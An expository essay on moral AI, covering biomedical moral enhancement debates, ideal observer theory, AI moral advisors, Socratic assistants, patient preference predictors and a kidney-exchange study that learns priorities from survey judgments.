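# Moral AI: Systems That Give Moral Advice or Predict Idealized Human Moral Judgment

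## Why some philosophers want to improve human moral judgment

Moral AI is software that would help people make better moral judgments, either by advising them or by predicting what they would think if they thought more clearly. Two groups of researchers have proposed different versions. Julian Savulescu, Hannah Maslen and Alberto Giubilini want an artificial moral advisor, a program that recommends the option that best fits moral criteria its user has supplied. Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, whose research program began at Duke University, want a system that learns from human judgments and predicts what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. It could predict one person's judgments or the combined judgments of many people.

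Both groups think that people's moral judgments often fall short of standards they themselves accept. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, give the example of quarantine. When bubonic plague broke out in India and Zaire in the 1990s, soldiers enforced quarantines, but they did not do so for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which had higher rates of illness and death. Hardly anyone would defend using soldiers to confine the sick only when the disease is unfamiliar, but sudden outbreaks frighten people more than slow ones.

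Savulescu turned to software after supporting a more drastic approach. Since 2008, he and the philosopher Ingmar Persson had argued for moral enhancement, which means deliberately making people morally better in judgment, motivation or conduct. Raising children well is one form of moral enhancement, but Persson and Savulescu wanted biomedical enhancement, using drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation.

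### The case for biomedical moral enhancement

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) point out that for nearly all of their history, humans lived in societies small enough for everybody to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. They hypothesize that human moral psychology evolved to fit those conditions and still does. People have a sense of justice, but it largely extends only to members of their own group.

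Technology, meanwhile, has made great harm easy. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people today, but very few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu think killing is easier than saving because a life, like other complex things, depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. The most extreme harm they describe is Ultimate Harm, which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. A nuclear superpower could cause it, but nobody could do an equally large good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will last forever.

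A few states acquired this power around the middle of the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu expect that many more people, perhaps millions, will acquire it during this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause mass death, a population of billions will include some who do. Faster scientific progress gives them better weapons, so in that one respect drugs that made people cleverer would make matters worse.

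Persson and Savulescu argue that education is not enough, because being good takes more than knowing what is good. A person must also want it strongly enough to override selfishness, favoritism towards kin and fear of strangers. Someone can learn that racism rests on falsehoods and still react with fear to people of other races. They suggest that this is why moral progress since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been so small compared with technological progress. They most want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and they think both have a biological basis. As evidence, they cite findings that identical twins have a similar sense of justice, and research by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen that found more empathy in women than in men. If biology shapes these dispositions, biomedical means might strengthen them. In 2008 they also argued that if safe and effective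 moral enhancement is ever developed, it should be compulsory.

Persson and Savulescu admit that the techniques are not imminent and may come too late. They conclude only that people should seek whatever means work, including biomedical ones. The weakest step in their argument is the one from biology to treatment. Knowing that a trait runs in families is not enough to work out how to raise it without side effects. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) describes how a drug that made individuals more cooperative could also make them more parochial and so set group against group, which is the failing Persson and Savulescu hope to cure.

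Another problem is that a lone attacker would presumably avoid the treatment, as critics cited in *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement* (Douglas, 2015) have objected. Persson and Savulescu reply that ordinary failings across whole populations can also lead to catastrophe. Their example is climate change, where a treatment could help even if some people refused it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the threat from a lone attacker, which made the original argument so urgent.

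### Harris and the freedom to fall

John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputes nearly every step of Persson and Savulescu's argument. He denies that harming is easier than helping, citing Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people aboard in December 2009, and smallpox vaccination, which has saved millions of lives. Persson and Savulescu answer that such rescues require a threat that somebody happens to be able to stop, while chances to kill come daily. They are more convincing about how often the chances arise, but Harris is more convincing about disasters that nobody intends. New diseases, asteroids and incompetence could also kill millions, and better motives would stop few of these disasters, while better science might stop many. Persson and Savulescu see no need to choose between improving motives and improving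 science.

Harris's best-known objection is that an intervention that made people always do what they know to be good would take away their freedom. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's God describes humans as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and Harris thinks freedom depends on being able to know the good without doing it. He argues that removing this ability would abolish virtue along with vice, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He prefers upbringing, wide reading, argument and whatever improves thinking in general. He points out that prejudice usually includes false beliefs about the people it targets, which evidence can correct. He also doubts that any drug could weaken only the bad aversions, since someone who felt no strong aversion to a person who had tortured a friend would have lost part of morality.

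Persson and Savulescu answer the objection about freedom with a dilemma. If people can be free even when prior causes fix all their choices, then a treatment that leads someone to do what she already thinks good leaves her as free as a person who is virtuous by nature. If freedom instead requires choices that no prior cause fixes, then no treatment can fix those choices either, and the freedom survives. The second argument is weaker, since a drug might turn an open choice into one that is fixed by prior causes. But the first has force against Harris, who leans towards the view that freedom and causation are compatible. Thomas Douglas adds, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, that people's ability to act well is no argument against helping them do so, and Harris himself concedes that people often give in to temptation.

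### The God machine

Savulescu and Persson devised a thought experiment in 2012 to find out how much the freedom to do wrong is worth, building on a famous case by Harry Frankfurt. A mechanism in your brain would make you decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You consider the reasons and decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism stays idle. You could not have decided otherwise, but you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else who decides rightly.

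In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe the God machine, a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter a mental state within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape. The person then has a change of heart or forgets the plan. The machine does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent a greater evil. They do not expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever. They want to know whether most people's revulsion at the idea has a rational basis.

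In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris argues that people can lose a freedom even if they never try to use it. He imagines a government that has secretly cancelled your passport. You may never try to travel, but you have already lost your freedom to leave. He also imagines that the machine has swapped a dying patient's hoarded painkillers for sugar pills. Persson and Savulescu would say that a person who happily stays in a room, not knowing that someone has locked it, stays there freely. The example comes from John Locke, who held that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go. Locke's distinction removes much of the disagreement. Frankfurt's case suggests that a person can deserve praise without having had an alternative, which is compatible with Harris's claim that the person has lost a liberty worth having.

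*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) argues that Harris's objection doesn't explain why the freedom to fall should outweigh moral conduct. It is hard to see why it should in cases of murder and torture, because these acts also take away the victims' freedom.

The God Machine thought experiment supports biomedical moral enhancement less than it may seem to. Persson and Savulescu themselves say the machine is not moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives, and Harris uses this admission in his argument. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu had wanted enhancement great enough to *ensure* that nobody would misuse weapons of mass destruction. The machine would rule out such misuse, whereas better motives would only make it less likely.

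### Sparrow on what counts as "more moral"

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, a reply to the God machine paper, Robert Sparrow asks what justifies the word "moral" in "moral enhancement". Sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody would say that it had improved the attacker. Changing feelings is not obviously enough either. Beer can make a timid person brave and ecstasy can make people compassionate, but courage can serve bad causes, and compassion for people nearby can crowd out duties to people far away. On many accounts of morality, especially Kantian ones, a person acts morally only when she acts for reasons she recognizes as good. To improve her morally, a drug would then have to make her love what deserves love and nothing else. Sparrow argues that calling anything less "moral enhancement" assumes that good behavior is what matters, which is roughly the consequentialist view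 that many other philosophers reject.

Persson and Savulescu later defined enhanced sympathy as a capacity to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it. This definition answers the conceptual complaint, but neither ecstasy nor alcohol enhances sympathy in this sense.

Sparrow also objects on political grounds. Following Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination, he compares people under the God machine to slaves with a kind master, who are unfree because the master could interfere, even if he never does. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's list of forbidden acts. But in their proposal the machine would also stop members of the assembly from taking murder or torture off the list, so voters would still be dominated on that point. Sparrow adds that in practice any enhancement program needs someone to decide what counts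 as being more moral, and a state that did so would impose one view of morality on citizens who hold another. He contrasts this with education, where the teacher owes the pupil reasons and the pupil can argue back.

Advice is more like teaching than like a drug, because a person can ask for the reasons behind it and then ignore it. But advice can be bad, and anyone who offers to correct moral judgments needs some idea of what a correct judgment would be.

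### Firth's ideal observer

Philosophers have long described such a standard by imagining a perfect judge. The best-known version comes from Roderick Firth's 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Firth proposed that to call an act right, or to apply any other ethical word to it, means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. He gave the observer six characteristics:

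- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can vividly imagine all those facts and use them at once.
- It is disinterested, with no stake of its own in the outcome.
- It is dispassionate, free of emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred.
- It is consistent in its judgments.
- It is normal in all other respects.

Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts because his definition of rightness would be circular if the observer already knew which acts are right. The observer has to know all the non-ethical facts, not only the morally relevant ones, because picking out the relevant ones would also require a moral view.

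Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) distinguishes two ways to understand the link between the observer's reaction and rightness. According to ideal observer theories proper, an act is right because the observer would approve of it. The alternative is that the act is already right, and the observer's approval is very good evidence of this. Plato raised the same question about piety and the gods. The observer cannot be wrong if its reaction makes acts right, but if the reaction is only evidence, even a perfectly informed and impartial judge might in principle be mistaken. Someone who uses the observer as evidence can therefore accept it as a guide and leave open what makes acts right, whereas someone who holds that the reaction constitutes rightness has to explain why the observer's six characteristics matter, and cannot answer that they produce the right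 verdicts.

Critics have long objected that no human being could be such an observer. Firth himself remarked that any plausible description of one would be a partial description of God. Kawall replies that the theory explains what rightness is, not how to deliberate. People also don't need to be ideal observers to predict how one would react, just as a zoologist can predict a bat's reactions without having echolocation. They know well enough, for example, that an ideal observer would condemn torture. This argument is convincing for torture but less helpful in hard cases, where facts are missing and people most want guidance.

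Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, doubts some of Kawall's solutions and prefers a less idealized judge. He takes this judge from Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to see themselves through others' eyes, discover that actual onlookers are often ignorant or partial, and so imagine one who is neither. Such a spectator can still share the blind spots of its society. In a society of slaveholders, for example, being fair to "all concerned" might mean being fair only to slaveholders. Ben-Moshe corrects for this by having the phrase cover everyone the act affects.

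Critics have also objected that the list leaves no place for emotion. Firth left out love and compassion because he thought they contribute knowledge and disinterestedness to a judge, which the observer already has (quoted in Campbell 2018). Richard Brandt softened the objection by reading the observer's "reaction" as a feeling of approval. Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, a Duke dissertation that Sinnott-Armstrong supervised, instead builds in benevolence, as an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures. That gives the observer a motive to care about suffering, but it also brings a substantive moral view into the definition, and Campbell's theory ends up as a form of utilitarianism.

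### Actual, idealized and aggregated judgments

Firth's idea can be applied more modestly, to real people one at a time. A person's actual judgment is the one she makes with whatever knowledge and prejudices she has at the time, while her idealized judgment is the one she would make without ignorance, confusion or bias. Aggregation combines many people's judgments, actual or idealized, into one ranking or decision.

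Suppose that five teachers have one free place on a school trip and must give it to Ruth or Marek. Four choose Ruth because Marek has missed so many lessons, so she wins a majority vote on their actual judgments. None of the four knows that Marek stayed at home to nurse his mother. Two of them would change their minds if they knew, so Marek would win a vote on the teachers' idealized judgments by three to two. Counting more actual judgments would not have helped, because the teachers who chose Ruth all lacked the same fact. The two who would still choose Ruth need not be confused or biased. They may think that a school should reward attendance whatever the reason for absence. Telling them more about Marek will not settle that disagreement, and someone still has to decide how to combine their view with the others'. For example, if the class teacher is one of the two and her vote counts three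 times, Ruth wins by four to three.

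## An AI advisor that applies the user's own values

If people who know the same facts can still disagree about what is right, one response is to advise each of them based on their own values. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) propose an AI that would do this. It would monitor physical and environmental factors that affect a person's moral decisions, point out her biases, and advise her on what to do given her values.

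A common objection to moral enhancement is that it cannot succeed because people will never agree on a single account of right action. Savulescu and Maslen think this is at most a problem for some biomedical methods, because an AI tailored to its user would leave people's different values in place. They also claim that such an AI would increase autonomy by helping people overcome psychological limitations that stop them from acting on their values.

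### How the advisor would weigh values

According to Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Savulescu and Maslen's AI has four parts:

- A moral environment monitor gives the user morally relevant information about her surroundings.
- A moral prompter tells her when a situation is morally important.
- A moral adviser suggests what she should do.
- A moral observer watches how she behaves.

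O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe the monitor a little differently, as detecting whatever makes the user reason badly, such as stress or lack of sleep, so that she can put off a decision. They also mention a moral organizer, which notifies her when she has not yet met a goal she set herself.

Before giving any advice, the AI would show the user a list of values, including helping others, not harming others, fairness, legality, environmental protection, family relationships and keeping promises. The user would give each value a weight between 0 and 1. For each action she could take, the AI would estimate how far it upholds or compromises each value, from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises), and adjust that score by the weight she gave the value. The simplest method is to multiply each score by its weight and add up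 the results.

Suppose a landlord learns in January that his tenant has taken in her sister, which puts the flat over the legal limit on occupants. He gives not harming others a weight of 1, legality a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. The software might score his options like this:

| Option | Not harming others (weight 1) | Legality (weight 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the sister leave now | −0.8 | 1 | −0.3 |
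| Let her stay until spring | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.35 |

The AI would advise him to let her stay. If he swapped the two weights, the scores would be 0.6 for making her leave and −0.2 for letting her stay, so the AI would advise him to make her leave.

The landlord chose the weights but not the scores. If the software rated the harm of making the sister leave at −0.1 instead of −0.8, that option would win by 0.4 to 0.35, even though his values had not changed. Whoever decides how the software estimates harm therefore influences the advice.

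Klincewicz reports that the AI could also adjust the weights to reflect what the user does. This seems to work against the proposal's purpose. If someone who values fairness keeps acting unfairly, the AI would lower the weight on fairness, and its advice would gradually move closer to the behavior it should correct.

### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu developed the idea into the artificial moral advisor, or AMA. They compare it to an ordinary restaurant app, which can already recommend places by price and distance. The AMA would differ only in adding a moral criterion. Suppose Nadia wants a cheap, decent dinner nearby and objects to intensive farming. The AMA would gather information about the city's restaurants, including where they buy their meat. It would then model this information by her criteria, for example as a map of the places that meet them, and compare those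 places. It would recommend the restaurant that best fits her standards and rank the others by how closely they comply. Without the AMA, Nadia might go by a restaurant's name or the color of its sign, which can wrongly suggest that the food is ethical.

Many people could not state their moral principles if asked. The AMA could ask them what they think is appropriate in different situations and work out rules from their answers. Users could also pick a ready-made version, such as one that a Catholic expert programmed for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires in a particular case.

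Giubilini and Savulescu present the AMA as a version of Firth's ideal observer. The AMA has no emotions, takes no side unless the user tells it to, and gives the same advice whenever the criteria, facts and question are the same. Firth's observer has to know every non-ethical fact, but the AMA needs only those relevant to its user's values, so it might look up farming methods for Nadia and kitchen wages for somebody else.

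Unlike an ideal observer's approval, the AMA's advice is conditional on the user's principles. If these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant. The AMA would help an egoist or a psychopath just as efficiently.

To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters" that limit the principles the AMA accepts, so that it would never advise anyone to kill or steal, for example. They argue that they need not settle whether morality is objective, since liberal societies already impose tolerance and the protection of life on people who may not believe in them. Stealing may occasionally be right, perhaps to save someone from starving, but they reply that such cases are rare and that a user who gets no advice is no worse off than she would be without an AMA.

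That is a good reply for a tool that mostly helps with shopping and restaurants. It is harder to say who should set the filters. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest consulting a pool of moral experts, but they don't explain who would choose the experts. A ban on advice to kill would be uncontroversial in most cases but would stop very few bad principles. A filter that required respect for everyone would stop more, but people disagree about what respect requires, so the experts would decide disputed questions for users.

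Some of the AMA's advice would also seem wrong to its users. Giubilini and Savulescu think this is useful because it could help people reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which their principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. Suppose a utilitarian's AMA tells her to give half her income to charity. She might decide that her principles require a large sacrifice and give a third, or she might conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and look for another theory. O'Neill and colleagues point out that this could simply be a way of lowering one's standards. The AMA can show her that her principle and her judgment conflict, but it can't tell her which to give up.

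Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the AMA could not replace emotions entirely, because people need emotions to endorse advice and act on it. They suggest adding sensors that warn users about their own condition. One study they cite linked low blood glucose to aggression between spouses, so a low-glucose warning might persuade someone to postpone an argument.

### Klincewicz's argument engine

Klincewicz thinks an advisor tied to its user's values can do little for people whose values are the problem. He imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it, because he grew up among racists. John gives fairness and benevolence the highest possible weights, so Savulescu and Maslen's AI advises him to report the officer. He ignores the advice because he thinks Chinese people don't count in such situations. Klincewicz concludes that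 the AI needs a "normative" role, in which it tells people what they ought to do and gives them reasons that do not depend on their prejudices.

Klincewicz proposes a program that constructs moral arguments. It would tell John that he should report the officer and argue for this from uncontroversial premises and a moral theory such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, perhaps whichever is closest to John's own outlook. John could still refuse, but he would at least have to face the conflict between his racism and these theories. Klincewicz also hopes to exploit people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, since John might accept an argument from a machine that he would reject from a person.

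Klincewicz denies that this would violate John's autonomy, because the program persuades him rather than coercing him. But Klincewicz's two hopes for the program conflict. If John changes his mind because he overrates computers, the argument has not persuaded him, and a bad argument might have worked just as well.

The two machines are also more alike than Klincewicz suggests. Both advise John to report the officer, and Klincewicz admits that John would probably ignore both. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, add that his criticism overlooks people who have reasonable values but apply them badly. They argue that these people could improve just by becoming better informed and more consistent. They think every advisor of this kind faces a dilemma. If it stays neutral, it does little for people with bad values. If it pushes particular moral views, people who don't share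 them can only obey or carry on as before, and its designers have to assume answers to questions philosophers still dispute.

### A Socratic assistant

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object to having a machine give verdicts. Once a user has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the machine's advice. She doesn't need to understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than she did before using it. She would also have little reason to question those values, especially if she thought the machine was reliable.

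They propose a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's moral reasoning and leaves the verdict to her. The user always gives the first answer. O'Neill and colleagues imagine Flora in a restaurant, unsure what to order after her friends have argued about animals and the climate. If she chose the salmon because she thinks fish don't suffer, the assistant would ask what evidence she has and what she means by suffering. If she had earlier refused chicken because farming harms the environment, it would ask whether the same reason applies to salmon. It could also describe the main positions in the debate about eating animals, warn her when she is too tired or hungry to think well, and help her carry out her final decision.

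*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021), a later version of the proposal, argues that earlier AI advisors, like biomedical enhancement, do not take the person's autonomy seriously enough. Volkman and Gabriels report that Lara wants users to become better at deciding on their own.

A defender of the AMA could reply that many everyday choices don't need a dialogue. In Giubilini and Savulescu's simplest example, a person holding an empty cup already knows she wants to recycle it. She needs to know what the cup is made of and where the contents of the nearest bin end up. Questions about her reasons for recycling would waste her time. The Socratic assistant makes more sense when someone's values conflict or she is unsure what they are.

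Volkman and Gabriels like the idea of a dialogue but not the assistant's neutrality. The real Socrates, they write, "was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian." They would rather have several AI mentors, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, who argue for their own traditions with the user and with each other. They accept that this could make moral improvement harder, and they think philosophy should make it harder. The mentors' biases would at least be obvious. An assistant presented as neutral still has to choose which of the user's beliefs to question, and this choice could steer the user unnoticed.

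### Reasons, skills and responsibility

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user who only wants advice that fits her own values could ever confirm that she was getting it. Designers, companies and standards bodies would all influence which options the advisor presents, how it orders them and how it scores them. The advisor would also need detailed information about her moral beliefs, which employers, landlords, divorce lawyers and governments might want to see.

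Suppose Flora is trying not to eat meat, but her grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. The advisor tells her to eat it. This advice fits her values, but she follows it only because the advisor gave it, without thinking about her grandmother's effort or feelings. On one view that O'Neill and colleagues discuss, acting morally requires understanding the reasons for the act, so Flora has not acted morally even though she did the right thing. She will also be no better at deciding what to do the next time this happens. An advisor could avoid both problems by explaining its reasons, but O'Neill and colleagues warn that machine-learning systems often reach their outputs in ways that nobody can translate into reasons a person would recognize. Savulescu and Maslen's weights are easier to explain, although the scores may not be.

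People who regularly leave moral decisions to a machine might also lose the ability to make them. O'Neill and colleagues call this an empirical question and want evidence on it before anyone releases such advisors. They think the danger is smaller when an AI trains people in advance than when it advises them on the spot. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) also worry about lost skills in *Rage against the authority machines*, and argue that advisors should inspire people to act morally instead of telling them how to act.

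Giubilini and Savulescu can reply that people already rely on others for moral guidance, for example when they ask themselves what someone they admire would do. O'Neill and colleagues think machines may be different, since it may be acceptable to rely on a person's advice partly because that person can be held responsible for it. If a friend advises Flora badly, she can blame the friend, who can apologize and take more care next time. Software cannot take responsibility in this way. The company that made it could, but it would probably reply that Flora chose the values and was free to ignore the advice.

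### Predicting what a patient would want

Some people can't ignore advice or answer a Socratic assistant's questions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. In such cases, relatives often have to make the choice the patient would have made. Earp and colleagues say that when the best treatment is unclear, relatives guess the patient's wishes only slightly better than chance, and many find the responsibility distressing.

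Annette Rid and David Wendler had already proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in age, gender, religion and so on. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not those of people who resemble her. Earp and colleagues, including Savulescu and Sinnott-Armstrong, responded with the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4.

The P4 would start from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and train it further on material by or about one patient. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records and her answers to questions about imaginary treatment choices. Relatives could add what they know about her. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family to decide, and how strong and certain these preferences are. Earp and colleagues want relatives to keep whatever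 legal authority they have and to treat the prediction as one piece of evidence. Ideally, the patient would have agreed to a P4 beforehand and chosen which data it could use.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they have not yet finished and formally tested a P4 of this design. Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others have tested a similar predictor that uses different machine-learning methods. Its accuracy was 70.6% at best, which matches or exceeds typical estimates for human relatives. Researchers can check such predictions only against what people say about hypothetical situations while they are still able to decide, and those people might choose differently in a real crisis.

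*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that better technology would not make P4s worth using. If the patient's records contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors should read it for themselves. Training a model on an email removes its context, such as whether she was joking or had written it ten years earlier. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will rely on patterns from its general training data, and so go back to guessing from what other people want. It may also express the guess in the patient's own style, making it more convincing than it should be. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's relevant statements and quote them with their dates and sources.

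This objection is strong, but it leaves out intermediate cases. A patient who never mentioned feeding tubes may have written hundreds of messages about independence, risk and her religion. No single message would show whether she would want a feeding tube, but together they might support a prediction, and Earp and colleagues expect the P4 to find such patterns. A fair test would compare the P4's accuracy with and without the patient's own data. If the personal data added little, Marchegiani would be right that the P4 mostly reflects what other people want.

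Even an accurate P4 might not respect the patient's autonomy. Some critics say that respecting someone means acting on her reasons, which a machine cannot appreciate. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody expects relatives to appreciate those reasons either. If a woman's brother remembers that she refused a certain treatment, doctors take this seriously even if he never understood why. But the brother is reporting a choice she made, and a P4 would often have no such choice to report, so its prediction cannot have the authority of a refusal. It could still be better than a relative's guess, particularly if she had agreed to its use.

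Earp and colleagues want the P4 to reflect the patient's deeper values, rather than predict exactly what the patient would have said. They give the example of a patient who refused intravenous drugs only because of an extreme fear of needles. A P4 that predicted the patient's actual choice would predict another refusal, but they think doctors should give the drugs if this fits the patient's deeper values. The P4 would then have to separate those values from the patient's fears, and a mistake could lead doctors to override a choice the patient really meant.

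## Predicting what people would judge if informed and unbiased

Similarly, the Duke researchers want to predict the moral judgments people would make on reflection, which may differ from what they say when tired, misinformed or prejudiced. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues proposed two starting points, game theory and machine learning.

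Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In one such situation, the trust game, the first player has $100 and can give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and gives it to the second player, who can return as much as he likes. If the first player gives up $50, the second receives $150, and if he returns $75, the first ends up with $125. If both players cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing, and the first, expecting this, would give up nothing. In experiments, people in both roles generally give money.

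Altruism could explain some of this, but Conitzer and colleagues think betrayal matters more. Keeping everything seems wrong because she trusted him, and a list of final payoffs leaves that out. In 2008, Conitzer and two co-authors had devised a way to account for that trust. They first solve the game for selfish players. They then change the second player's preferences so that he wants the first player to do at least as well as in that solution, provided he does no worse himself, and solve the game again. In the trust game, he now wants her to get back at least what she gave up. The method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened.

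The machine-learning approach is more flexible. Researchers describe many dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people which action is right in each, and train a program on the answers. Conitzer and colleagues argue that combining many people's views could produce something better than any one person's view, because individual mistakes would be "washed out in the aggregate". They were replying to critics who had objected that such a program could never be morally better than the people who trained it.

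This works if people make different mistakes. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all lack the same fact, like the teachers who didn't know why Marek had missed lessons, asking more people won't help. The program would also have to correct the mistakes that people share.

### The kidney-exchange study

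Programmers can try to build morality into software from the top down, by giving it a general principle to apply. But philosophers disagree about which principle to use, and a principle such as minimizing harm might imply that the machine should kill everyone. A bottom-up system learns from people's judgments about particular cases, without assuming any theory. It needs a huge amount of data, and it may predict a judgment without revealing any reason for it. The Duke group prefers a hybrid, in which people say which features matter and the software learns from their choices how much each one counts.

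In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this on kidney exchange. Suppose a husband wants to give his wife a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and a sister has the same problem with her brother. If the sister's kidney suits the wife and the husband's suits the brother, the two pairs can swap. With many pairs, the combinations become too complex for people to work through, so exchanges in several countries use algorithms.

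Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Among attributes to consider, participants mentioned age 80 times, health-related behavior such as diet and drug use 53 times, and other aspects of health 44 times. The researchers kept these three because the next attribute, having dependents, had only 18 mentions. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count.

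They then gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each of the 28 pairs should get a single kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

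To turn these choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest. If patient *i* has score pᵢ and patient *j* has score pⱼ, the probability that a person chooses *i* is:

P(*i* over *j*) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

They set the highest score at 1 and estimated the others from the choices:

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
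| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For the top two patients, the formula gives 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.236), or about 0.81, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first. The scores only indicate how often people would choose one patient over another. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, but that doesn't mean people think saving the first is four times as important.

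Survey participants were never asked whether two patients with high scores should come before three with lower scores, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive kidneys. It then picks the matching with the highest total score among those that help that many patients. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. Only one of those two can swap with the first, so the algorithm picks the one with the higher score.

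### What the scores changed

Freedman and colleagues compared this algorithm with one that breaks ties arbitrarily, running each through 20 five-year simulations. Patients and donors entered and left the pool every day, and half of the planned transplants fell through, as often happens in real exchanges. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. The one that broke ties arbitrarily matched every kind of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the top-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind.

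The choice of algorithm affected almost only the pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. A low score would therefore do little harm to a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but it could do a lot of harm to one with type O.

The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order. This made almost no difference, so only the ranking mattered, and nobody has to defend the claim that one patient deserves exactly four times the weight of another. Counting how often people chose each patient gives the same ranking, so the statistical model contributed little to the result, and the choice of attributes and participants mattered more.

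Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants might not represent the public, and the patients in the survey had only two possible ages, which is too few. Whoever sets the priorities should be able to ask experts, for example about the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should also have a say. The survey also described a waiting list for kidneys, whereas each patient in an exchange brings a donor. People might think that bringing a donor gives every patient in the exchange a stronger claim to a kidney, whatever their age or drinking habits.

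### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

The kidney scores reflect people's actual judgments, including any mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) how an AI might correct those mistakes. A transplant surgeon told them he had been woken at 3 a.m. with the news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

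Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would train an AI on the surgeon's own judgments about hundreds of imaginary cases, then use it to predict what he would decide without ignorance, confusion or bias. The surgeon would still make the decision, but he could be more confident in his choice if the prediction matched it. A different prediction would give him a reason to think again or to consult the hospital's ethics committee.

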